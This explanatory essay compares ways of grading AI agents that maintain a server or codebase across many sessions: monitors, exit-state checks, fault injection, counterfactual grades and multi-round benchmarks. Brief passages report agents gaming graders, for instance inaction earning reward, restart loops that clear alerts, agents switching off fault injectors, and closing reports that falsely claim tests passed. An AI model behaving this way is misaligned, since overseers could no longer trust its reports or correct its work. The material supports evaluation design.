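The careful session and the session that inherited a failure deserve good grades, because both left the server ready for a busy week. The inaction did no harm, but only because the week was quiet; 45 GB of new logs would have filled the disk. The flawed repair will take the server down at its next restart.

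### Violations during the session

A monitor for G up reads the 120 snapshots of each session. It reports "violated" for the careful work, because of the restart, and for the inherited failure, because the server was down for the first 12 minutes. It reports "undecided" for the other two sessions, so the only violations are in the two sessions that deserve good grades. A rule that every outage must end within five minutes would clear the careful work, but the inherited outage would still break it.

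The assume-guarantee contracts of Xiao and colleagues treat the inherited failure more fairly. The session started outside the entry condition, so the outage does not count against the AI system. But a failed assumption cancels the guarantee, so an AI system that found the server down and left it down would get the same verdict. The company therefore needs a second contract for such sessions, for example "if the server is down at the start, it is up within 30 minutes, and the disk holds at most 30 GB of logs at the end".

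### Why a clean record is not a pass

When no violation of "always up" has been seen, the right entry is "undecided". Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns against treating "no violation seen" as a pass.

Rules about the session itself do get a final verdict when it ends, so a grade sheet should list them separately. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, an agent must send a confirmation after each refund. The verdict stays open while a confirmation is outstanding, and the agent fails if the session ends without one.

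The difference between "undecided" and a pass matters when the company adds up results. If the sessions are independent, fifty "undecided" verdicts in a row support an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the chance of a violation during a session, by the 3/n rule. They contain no information about the 166 hours between sessions. If the same fifty results were recorded as passes, they would look like proof that the caretaker is reliable.

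It matters even more if the grade is a reward in training. If an AI system earns one point for every session without a violation, the inaction earns a point and the careful work earns nothing. Training would favour skipping any update that needs a restart, ending sessions early so that fewer snapshots can record an outage, and delaying problems until after the last snapshot. Giving no point for "undecided" removes the reward for inaction, but the reward for good work then has to come from another test.

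Rules of the form "before doing X, do Y" have the same weakness, because a session that never does X satisfies them all. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) avoids this in a reward for agents that follow set procedures. Half of the reward is a compliance score, which is the share of the rules satisfied, weighted by importance, and some of the rules require particular actions. The other half comes from giving the correct answer and staying close to a reference run. Training a small model on 300 examples raised its accuracy by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 on procedures left out of the training. Unlike a Monday's work on the server, though, those tasks have a known correct run.

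Rewarding the absence of alerts is no better. The *SREGym* paper (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of tests for AI agents that repair online services, reports that a simple loop of restarts can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in an earlier test, ITBench. The restarts clear the alert but leave the defect in place.

### Checking the exit state

Checking the exit condition requires only the size of the logs. The check accepts the careful work (20 GB), the flawed repair (25 GB) and the inherited failure (22 GB). It rejects the inaction (55 GB) even though the following week went well. That rejection is correct because the grade should not depend on how busy the website is.

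The check is wrong about the flawed repair because nobody thought to include the settings file. A longer checklist helps only with problems somebody has foreseen. Clark and colleagues broaden theirs to cover both what users see, such as the share of requests that succeed, and the state of the programs inside the system.

The grader should also take these readings directly, not from the AI system's closing report. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) used language models to review complete records of coding sessions. Of 32 reviews of one model's work, seven flagged unreliable checking or reporting, including final reports that tests had passed when the record showed failed checks. A test of the final state can also miss brittle shortcuts and skipped checks that are visible in the full record.

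### Injecting a fault

"If the server crashes, it is up again within five minutes" is a claim about readiness. A week without a crash cannot refute it and gives it little support. The grader can test it by *fault injection*, which means causing a fault on purpose and watching what happens. When the session ends, the grader kills the web server's process and starts a timer. After five minutes, the grader knows whether the server recovered from this crash in time. The claim is open-ended, but the test is bounded because the grader causes the crash and the claim sets a deadline for recovery.

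The server from the flawed repair fails this test because it reads the faulty file and does not start. The other three servers recover, but the one from the idle session passes only because it has a working restart script from an earlier session. The grader can detect the inaction by adding 70 GB of logs to a copy of each server. The disks from the other three sessions then reach 90, 95 and 92 GB, while the disk from the idle session would need 125 GB.

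A passed test shows recovery from one fault on one occasion. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a 5 per cent chance of random failure takes about 60 successful recoveries in a row. Crashing the live server for a test also causes downtime. If recovery takes one minute, weekly tests use about four of the 43 minutes in the monthly error budget. Testing a copy avoids this downtime, but the result applies to the live server only if the copy behaves the same way.

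Artificial faults also differ from real ones. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) studies how AI agents' actions survive interruptions by killing processes and raising artificial disk errors. According to the paper, such tests run the real recovery code but are not equivalent to a power cut or a hardware failure.

Fault injection can also test the AI system itself, if the grader injects the fault before or during the session. Clark and colleagues recommend injecting defects and not just symptoms. An agent can find and correct a wrong port number, but if a tool keeps dropping network packets, the only fix is to stop the tool. They also point out that in two earlier tests, an agent could find the injecting programs and switch them off, whereas SREGym hides these programs.

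*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting much like the company's. It starts an AI agent every two minutes for a session of at most 110 seconds, and the workspace carries over between sessions. Meanwhile, a hidden program introduces faults and later removes them. A repair counts only if the agent acts before the program removes the fault, so the agent gets no credit for the program's clean-up.

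If the grader always kills the same process, training will favour servers that survive that fault, even if they fail under others. The company can reduce this risk by choosing the fault at random from a long list that the AI system cannot see.

### Measuring the distance to a violation

A grade can also reflect how close the server came to trouble. *Signal temporal logic*, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies temporal operators to measured quantities such as disk use. Its *robustness score* replaces true and false with a margin. For the condition u ≤ 100, where u is the size of the logs in gigabytes, the margin at one moment is 100 − u. The operators then combine margins:

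- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period.
- "Eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Not" changes the sign.

A positive score means the record satisfies the requirement, and a negative score means it does not. With a score of 25 GB, the requirement would still hold even if every reading were wrong by up to 25 GB. This margin protects against a faulty gauge but not against anything that happens after the last reading.

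For "the logs never exceed 100 GB during the session", the scores are 25 for the careful work, 45 for the inaction, 40 for the flawed repair and 0 for the inherited failure. Both poor sessions score higher than both good ones. When a session clears the disk, the margin is smallest at the start, before the AI system has done anything, so the score mostly measures the conditions the system inherited.

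Applying the score to the exit condition works better. The margin 30 − u at the end is +10 for the careful work, −25 for the inaction, +5 for the flawed repair and +8 for the inherited failure. With this score, unlike a pass or fail grade, training can also reward partial progress. A session that reduces the logs from 55 to 35 GB still misses the exit condition, but its score rises from −25 to −5. The company should cap the score, however, or training will favour deleting every log, including those an engineer needs to investigate a fault.

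The flawed repair still gets a positive score because disk space is unrelated to the settings file. Requirements with several parts are also a problem because "and" compares their margins directly, so somebody has to decide how many gigabytes are worth one day of certificate validity.

Measuring the distance from a violation in the obvious unit can also mislead. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes helicopter landing zones that must be at least 4 km from a threat unless terrain shields them. A zone 3 km away in the open breaks the rule, but one 2.5 km away and shielded by a hill satisfies it. On a server, 45 GB of free space may last three weeks, or an hour if a program starts logging the same error thousands of times a second. Dividing the free space by the highest plausible growth rate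 gives a time to violation, which is closer to what the company needs to know.

### Waiting before grading

The grader could wait a week, until the next Monday, and check whether the server stayed up. In the example, all four servers did, so all four sessions would get the same grade.

A short wait is still useful for catching relapses. In one of Tian and colleagues' worked examples, an agent restarts a service and the symptom disappears but then returns. The agent gets no credit, because the service must stay healthy until the fault's scheduled removal. Clark and colleagues include *metastable* failures, in which an overload continues after its cause has gone. In one of them, a hotel-booking application gives up on each internal connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A brief strain on the processors makes requests time out, and the retries then keep the application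 overloaded. A single check made during a pause in such a failure could pass even though the application hasn't recovered.

One difficulty with longer waits is that rare triggers take a long time to appear. If the server restarts at random, once in ten weeks on average, a one-week watch has only about a 10 per cent chance of exposing the flawed repair. The grader would have to watch for 30 weeks to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

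The other difficulty is attribution, because the AI system will have changed the server about 30 more times by then. Even after one week, an outage can be blamed on the wrong session. Suppose the next session installs an update that needs a restart. The server reads the faulty file and stays down, and the outage is recorded under a session that did nothing wrong. To find the session responsible, the company needs a copy of each exit state, so it can restart the copies one by one and find the first that fails.

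### Comparing with doing nothing

A *counterfactual* grade compares what happened with what would have happened without the session. Tian and colleagues measure harm to users as the estimated number of requests that fail or take more than 2.5 seconds during the run. They divide this by the number for a run with the same scheduled faults and no agent. If there are 120 such requests with the agent and 240 without it, the result is 50 per cent. If there are 300 with the agent, it is 125 per cent, and users would have been better off without the agent. Several of the agents they tested did worse than no agent, in one case reaching 150.5 per cent.

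For the company's servers, the careful work comes out ahead in this comparison, because an untouched disk with 75 GB of logs would have filled up on Friday. The handling of the inherited failure comes out far ahead, because the server would otherwise have stayed down. Inaction matches the untouched server exactly. But the flawed repair also looks like an improvement, because the pages were faster all week and the server didn't restart.

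If a server needs no work, the best possible result is one no different from doing nothing. Only a check of the exit state can distinguish this from a case where the server needed work and the agent made no difference. To compare the harm in the agent's run with the harm in a run where nothing is done, the grader should subtract rather than divide, because the ratio is undefined when neither run harms anyone.

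A reward based on this comparison can be larger when a session starts from a worse state, because there is more to improve. An AI system that maintains the same server every week could therefore earn large rewards by leaving a problem one Monday and repairing it the next. Comparing whole months removes most of that incentive.

The company can't run the same week twice on a live server, so it would have to replay recorded traffic to an untouched copy. But real visitors might have behaved differently if the pages had been slower. Even in a laboratory, noise in the baseline affects the comparison. Tian and colleagues use a single recording without an agent as the baseline for each version of their test.

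### The verdicts side by side

| Method | Careful work | Harmless inaction | Flawed repair | Inherited failure | Misleading about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for G up during the session | violated | undecided | undecided | violated | the two good sessions |
| Exit state, at most 30 GB of logs | met | not met | met | met | flawed repair |
| Injected crash, five minutes to recover | recovers | recovers | stays down | recovers | inaction |
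| Smallest disk margin in the session | 25 GB | 45 GB | 40 GB | 0 GB | all four |
| Margin to the exit condition | +10 GB | −25 GB | +5 GB | +8 GB | flawed repair |
| One-week watch | no outage | no outage | no outage | no outage | inaction and flawed repair |
| Comparison with doing nothing | better | same | better | better | flawed repair |

No single row grades all four sessions correctly, but the exit check and the injected crash do so together, because the disk check catches the inaction and the crash exposes the faulty file. Both could still miss a different fault. If the AI system had scheduled a job to delete customer data at the end of the month, the disk would have room and the server would restart normally, but the data would be lost three weeks later.

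### Faults that the grader cannot see

Some faults leave no sign in the grader's record, and others leave one only after a delay. Bollig studies this as a diagnosis problem, in which an observer must infer an invisible error from visible events. In his four example systems, the visible event p normally occurs at every step, and an error may occur at any time.

| What the observer sees | When the observer knows of the error |
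|---|---|
| p at the error and at the next step, then r forever | two steps after the error |
| no p at the error, then p forever | at once |
| p forever, as if nothing had happened | never |
| p for some finite number of steps, then r forever | eventually, with no upper limit on the delay |

Suppose an episode damages the server's backup while the website keeps working. If another program tests every backup two days after its creation, the grader can wait two days and be sure. If nobody ever opens the backups, a good and a bad episode leave identical records, so any grade based on the record must either accept the bad episode or reject the good one. If every damaged backup is eventually discovered but there is no limit on how long that takes, some faults could appear after any watch period the grader chooses.

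Ferrando shows that, in general, a grader can always give the correct verdict exactly when any two possible histories that look the same to it deserve the same verdict. If two such histories deserve different verdicts, the grader will get at least one of them wrong. If no such pair exists, the grader can in principle find a possible history that fits the record and give the verdict that history deserves.

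An active test can show the grader damage that the ordinary record would never have shown. Restoring the backup on a spare machine reveals the damage immediately, and fault injection does the same for the settings file.

A fault may also be missed because nobody checks where it is visible. Clark and colleagues simulated a disk that occasionally failed to read data. In three runs each, two AI agents blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed the standard disk diagnostics. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports a monitor that could not detect one kind of fault at all. The experimenters corrupted 374 tool calls but kept their format valid. Because the corrupted calls ran normally, the monitor raised an alarm in only 3.2 per cent of these runs, compared with 3.5 per cent of runs of the same tasks without corruption.

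### Runtime monitors for language-model agents

Several monitors from 2026 check temporal rules while a language-model agent works. They check the agent's tool calls, such as "delete this file" or "send this payment", not its reasoning. Most of their rules concern the past, for example "before any deletion, somebody approved it". A monitor can determine whether a call breaks such a rule when the agent makes the call, and block it if it does. Elkoussy and Perez postpone checking rules about the future, such as "every opened file is eventually closed", until the run has ended.

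Xiao and colleagues tested their contracts on customer-service tasks with written procedures. Without any safeguard, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly refused 32 per cent of forbidden requests and completed 91 per cent of permitted ones. With the contracts, it refused 98 per cent and completed 90 per cent. Two alternatives also blocked most forbidden requests but made the agent refuse much legitimate work. With the procedures in its instructions, it refused 94 per cent of forbidden requests and completed 64 per cent of permitted ones. With a second language model judging each call, it refused 98 per cent and completed 24 per cent.

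The same monitor can grade finished runs. On another set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the subject area, but it never did so without breaking a rule in at least one attempt. Most of the gap comes from a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without this rule, the agent met both standards on 59, 26 and 19 per cent of tasks in the three areas. A count of violations therefore depends heavily on which rules the grader includes.

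A monitor's response to a violation also affects the result. Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses in seven models. Blocking a call once with a warning, then letting the agent repeat it, improved compliance in five of them. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst option for four, because the agent had no chance to recover.

A blocked attempt raises a related problem for grading. Ferrando considers the rule "the agent never makes an unapproved request". If the agent makes one and the monitor blocks it, the rule is still permanently broken, so a monitor that blocks whenever the rule is broken would reject all later requests, including approved ones. He recommends keeping the attempt in the record but judging each new request by the actions that actually took effect. In his controlled test with six unsafe and 28 safe requests, all six unsafe requests went through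 without monitoring. Two went through with only a monitor for approvals and backups, and two with only a monitor for the content and destination of reports. Using both monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the safe ones.

These results depend on complete records. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to existing recordings of AI agents under attack. The rules flagged 71.8 per cent of 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless individually, and 70.1 per cent of 1,931 successful attacks from another collection. They also flagged 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless runs. The second collection contains no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. In its banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless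 runs. More specific rules, such as checking where a payee's name came from, did better, but an attacker could defeat a simple version by planting one line of text in the record.

The monitor by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues tries each call on a simulated copy of the world before deciding whether to allow it. In a simulation of medical evacuation flights, all nine attacks succeeded without the monitor and none succeeded with it. The monitor refused none of the nine harmless runs. But its rules cover only the past and the present, so they cannot express "the casualty must reach a surgical facility". For the company's server, such a monitor could enforce "make a backup before changing any settings". The crash test would have to check whether the new settings survive a restart.

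## What benchmarks of AI software maintenance have measured

A grade for one episode does not show how small faults add up over many. In 2026 several research groups studied this by having AI systems work on the same software for many rounds. Most of their *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method, involve changing a program's code. Others involve repairing a running service, which is closer to the work on the company's server.

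For code, the condition to maintain is usually that the program's tests pass. A mature project has a *test suite*, often thousands of small programs that each check one behaviour, such as whether the site rejects a wrong password. A *regression* is a change that makes a passing test fail.

### What single tasks leave out

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 separate tasks from 12 Python projects. In each task, an AI agent gets a problem report and the project's code, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes meant to solve the problem. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) point out in *TDAD* that the benchmark's software also records how many previously passing tests a patch breaks, but the public rankings omit this number.

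They gave 100 of the tasks to Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model that runs on a home computer. Its 86 patches broke 562 of 9,245 passing tests, or 6.08 per cent. When the model also received a list of the tests that each change put at risk, the figure fell to 1.82 per cent. Almost all of that improvement came from two tasks. In one, the number of broken tests fell from 322 to 12. In the other, the model broke 80 tests without the list and produced no patch with it. The share of patches that broke at least one test did not fall (26 of 86 without the list, 25 of 74 with it), so the list brought no improvement by the standard "no passing test ever breaks".

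Tests also miss faults that a person would notice. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed patches written by models from 2024 and 2025. Alonso and colleagues summarise the result as showing that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

### SWE-CI: up to 20 rounds on one project

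*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) built 100 tasks from the histories of 68 Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the goal is to pass all the tests of a later version. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart.

The work takes at most 20 rounds. In each round, an AI agent called the architect reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements in plain language. A second agent, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. A separate program then runs the tests. The next round starts from whatever code the programmer left, so a clumsy design in one round can make later rounds harder.

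To score a run, Chen and colleagues first measure how far each version of the code has come. Let n(c) be the number of tests that code c passes, c₀ the starting code and c* the target. The *normalized change* a(c) is

- (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀)) if c passes at least as many tests as c₀,
- (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) if it passes fewer.

Suppose the starting code passes 60 tests and the target code passes 100. Code that passes 80 tests then scores 0.5, and code that passes 45 scores −0.25. A score of 1 means the agents have reached the target, and −1 means they have broken everything that worked at the start.

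The *EvoScore* of a run with N rounds is a weighted average of these values:

e = (γ¹a(c₁) + γ²a(c₂) + … + γᴺa(c_N)) / (γ¹ + γ² + … + γᴺ).

With γ = 1 this is the plain average. A larger γ gives later rounds more weight, which rewards agents whose early work makes later changes easier. For example, an agent that scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in three rounds and another that scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 both average 0.5, but with γ = 2 the first gets 0.37 and the second 0.63. As γ rose, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings and those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose, while Anthropic's Claude Opus models led throughout.

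EvoScore can hide regressions because a(c) depends only on how many tests pass, so a round that repairs five tests and breaks five others leaves it unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the *zero-regression rate*, the share of tasks in which no passing test breaks in any round. Most of the 20 models they tested had a rate below 0.25, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 0.5.

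"No passing test ever breaks" is a safety property, and a record that ends with a regression is a bad prefix, which no later repair can undo. This makes the rate a harsh measure, because a run that breaks one test in round 2 and repairs it in round 3 fails just like a run that breaks half the suite. A run's complete record can also confirm that it had no regressions, but only in the rounds it covers.

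### From a rate per run to a risk per round

The product formula for a chain of episodes can roughly convert these rates into a risk per round. If every round had the same independent risk r of a regression, a run of 20 rounds would stay clean with probability (1 − r)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.25 gives a risk of about 6.7 per cent per round, and 0.5 gives about 3.4 per cent. With one round a week, the chance of a year without a regression would be 2.7 per cent in the first case and 16.5 per cent in the second.

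Real runs vary in length, unlike those in this model. Twenty rounds is the maximum, and the stronger AI models often reached the target sooner. An AI model that stays clean in half of its ten-round runs has the same 6.7 per cent risk per round as one that stays clean in a quarter of its 20-round runs. Some of the best AI models' lead may therefore come from shorter runs rather than safer changes.

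For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models solve the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. For 11 models, however, later regressions tended to affect a smaller part of the test suite.

The instructions also forbade both agents to run any tests themselves. A human programmer would normally run them before handing over the code and catch many regressions that way. The published rates measure how often an agent breaks something when it sees the test results only after the round, and an agent that can test its own work would probably do better. Chen and colleagues compare the models with human developers on code style but not on regressions, so the study does not show whether people would have finished more of these runs without regressions.

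### SWE-Milestone: the same work with and without a reset

A low score over many rounds could simply mean that the tasks are hard. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *SWE-Milestone* by giving agents the same tasks in two settings. They released the benchmark in March 2026 as EvoClaw and later revised it. It has 98 *milestones*, each a coherent piece of development work, from seven open-source projects in five programming languages. An average milestone has about 17 tests that should start to pass and 6,218 that must keep passing.

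In the isolated setting, the agent starts each milestone from the code that the project's developers had at that point, so the work resembles a chain of episodes in which somebody restores the entry condition before each one. In the continuous setting, the agent builds on its own earlier work. Scores were above 80 per cent in the isolated setting and at most 38.03 per cent in the continuous one. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2 to 21.1 per cent.

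A milestone's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. *Recall* is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. *Precision* is (f + 1)/(f + b + 1), where f is the number of tests fixed and b the number broken.

| Model and agent software | Score | Precision | Recall | Milestones fully resolved |
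|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 38.0% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 29.6% | 29.6% | 47.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 28.9% | 27.8% | 49.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

These precision figures probably make the software look worse than it was. Suppose an agent fixes all 17 new tests of a milestone and breaks 34 old ones. Its precision is 18/52, or about 35 per cent, although more than 99 per cent of the 6,218 old tests still pass. The share of fully resolved milestones is an even stricter measure, because a milestone fails if one test among thousands breaks.

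Cumulative recall grew almost linearly over the course of a run, so the agents could still build new features late in the run, but precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues followed individual tests in the runs of Claude Opus 4.6, from the first failure until the agent repaired the fault or the run ended. In later milestones, a growing share of the failures came from earlier mistakes, and some faults stopped later tests from running at all.

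Agents that read more of the code before changing it tended to score higher than others using the same software. The worst results came from agents that edited the same files repeatedly but rarely ran tests. Both patterns are correlations, and a stronger model may have better habits as well as better results.

This comparison is the clearest evidence that grading milestones in isolation misses harm that appears later, because the milestones are the same in both settings. But the newest models tested are from early 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since then.

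### SlopCodeBench: living with one's own design

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), first published in March, is a similar benchmark with more recent scores. It has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint and extends it at each later one to meet new requirements. In one problem, a tool that searches Python code must later handle other languages and then repair the code it finds. At each checkpoint the agent sees its old code but not its earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

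A checkpoint counts as strictly solved if the program passes its tests and those from all earlier checkpoints. None of the 15 models in the paper strictly solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, strictly solved 14.8 per cent of the checkpoints. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, an undated leaderboard that includes models from autumn 2026, shows only a small improvement. For each model, the table gives the run with the highest strict rate.

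| Model | All tests so far | New tests only | Core new tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% |

GPT-5.5 passed every test at 29 checkpoints, and GPT-6 Astra did so at 32. GPT-6 Astra passed all the new tests at 62 checkpoints, but at 30 of these its program failed at least one older test. Not every such failure is a regression, since tests for a requirement that the program never met also keep failing. Still, a grader who ran only the new tests would have approved almost twice as many checkpoints as one who ran every test.

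Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code's *verbosity* and *erosion*. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches, which are hard to change safely. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 per cent of the histories of 473 human-written projects.

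The newer models have partly improved on these measures. The human projects average 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.32 and 0.49. The GPT-6 Astra run in the table scored 0.16 and 0.56, so its code is less verbose than the human average but more eroded than GPT-5.5's.

The evidence that erosion predicts failures is weak so far. When Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code, erosion fell by a third to more than a half, but the strict solve rate also fell, by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Eight checkpoints may be too few for the benefits of cleaner code to appear. Erosion still seems a natural part of an exit condition, because two programs that pass the same tests today can differ in how hard they will be to change next month.

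### Repairing live services

Benchmarks for operations work test agents by injecting faults. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reported that agents resolved only 11.4 per cent of its scenarios about keeping online services running. AIOpsLab, another 2025 benchmark, works similarly.

Progress since then has been fast. SREGym (Clark et al., May 2026) has 90 problems, including 34 taken from these two earlier benchmarks. On those 34, Stratus, an agent built for operations work, repaired the fault in 83.3 per cent of runs using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all 90 problems, repair rates ranged from 40.4 to 78.5 per cent depending on the combination of agent and model, and no combination both diagnosed the fault correctly and repaired it in more than 60.7 per cent of runs.

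The agents did much worse on the 13 problems with kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lacked, such as faulty disks and overloads that sustain themselves. These are the shares of runs with a correct diagnosis and a working repair, without distracting events:

| Agent | Problems from older benchmarks | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
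| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |

Each figure in the last column comes from only 39 runs, but the drop is large for all three agents. A high score on familiar faults is therefore poor evidence of how well an agent will handle unfamiliar ones, and some unfamiliar faults will occur on any server that runs long enough.

When the agents misdiagnosed the fault, they still repaired the system in 22 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the agent, the model and whether there were distracting events. Sometimes an agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and sometimes it kept trying until something worked. Users benefit either way, but if nobody knows why the service recovered, it is harder to judge whether the exit state will last until the next visit.

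More recent results cover diagnosis only. In ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench made by IBM and the testing company Artificial Analysis, agents search stored records for the causes of a failure but do not repair anything. An agent's score falls if it blames unrelated components as well as the real causes. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) reports that at the benchmark's launch on 27 May 2026, every leading model scored below 50 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.7 first at 47 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, an undated leaderboard that already lists GPT-6 Astra, puts GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2 per cent.

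By contrast, GPT-6 Astra found the cause every time in *RCA Bench*, an undated test by Edge Delta, which sells monitoring software. A vendor's own test is weak evidence, but the difference suggests that diagnosis scores depend heavily on which incidents the testers choose.

SREGym and ITBench start each problem with a fresh system, so they measure reactive maintenance in a single episode. They do not measure whether a service is as sound after an agent's hundredth repair as after its first. SRE-Marathon comes closer to measuring this, since its short sessions all run on one continuing system.

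### If a model made no mistakes

Suppose a future model completed all 100 SWE-CI tasks, with 20 rounds each, and never broke a passing test. Treating each task as one independent trial, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the chance of a regression in a run of 20 rounds. Ten years of weekly rounds are 26 such runs. At the upper bound, the chance of completing them all without a regression would be 0.97²⁶, or about 45 per cent. A model with a perfect score could therefore still be more likely than not to cause a regression within ten years.

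Even this calculation holds only if future work resembles the benchmark. The SWE-CI tests come from a later version of each project, so its developers had already worked out what the software should do. Some of the tests that matter for next week's update to the company's server may not exist yet, and the record won't show a regression in behaviour that no test covers.

The company can use SWE-Milestone's design to learn more about its own server. It could replay last year's 52 updates on two copies of the server, resetting one to a known good state before each update and keeping the AI system's changes on the other. If the second copy fails more often, the difference estimates how much harm carries over from one update to the next, which weekly grades on a freshly reset server can't measure.
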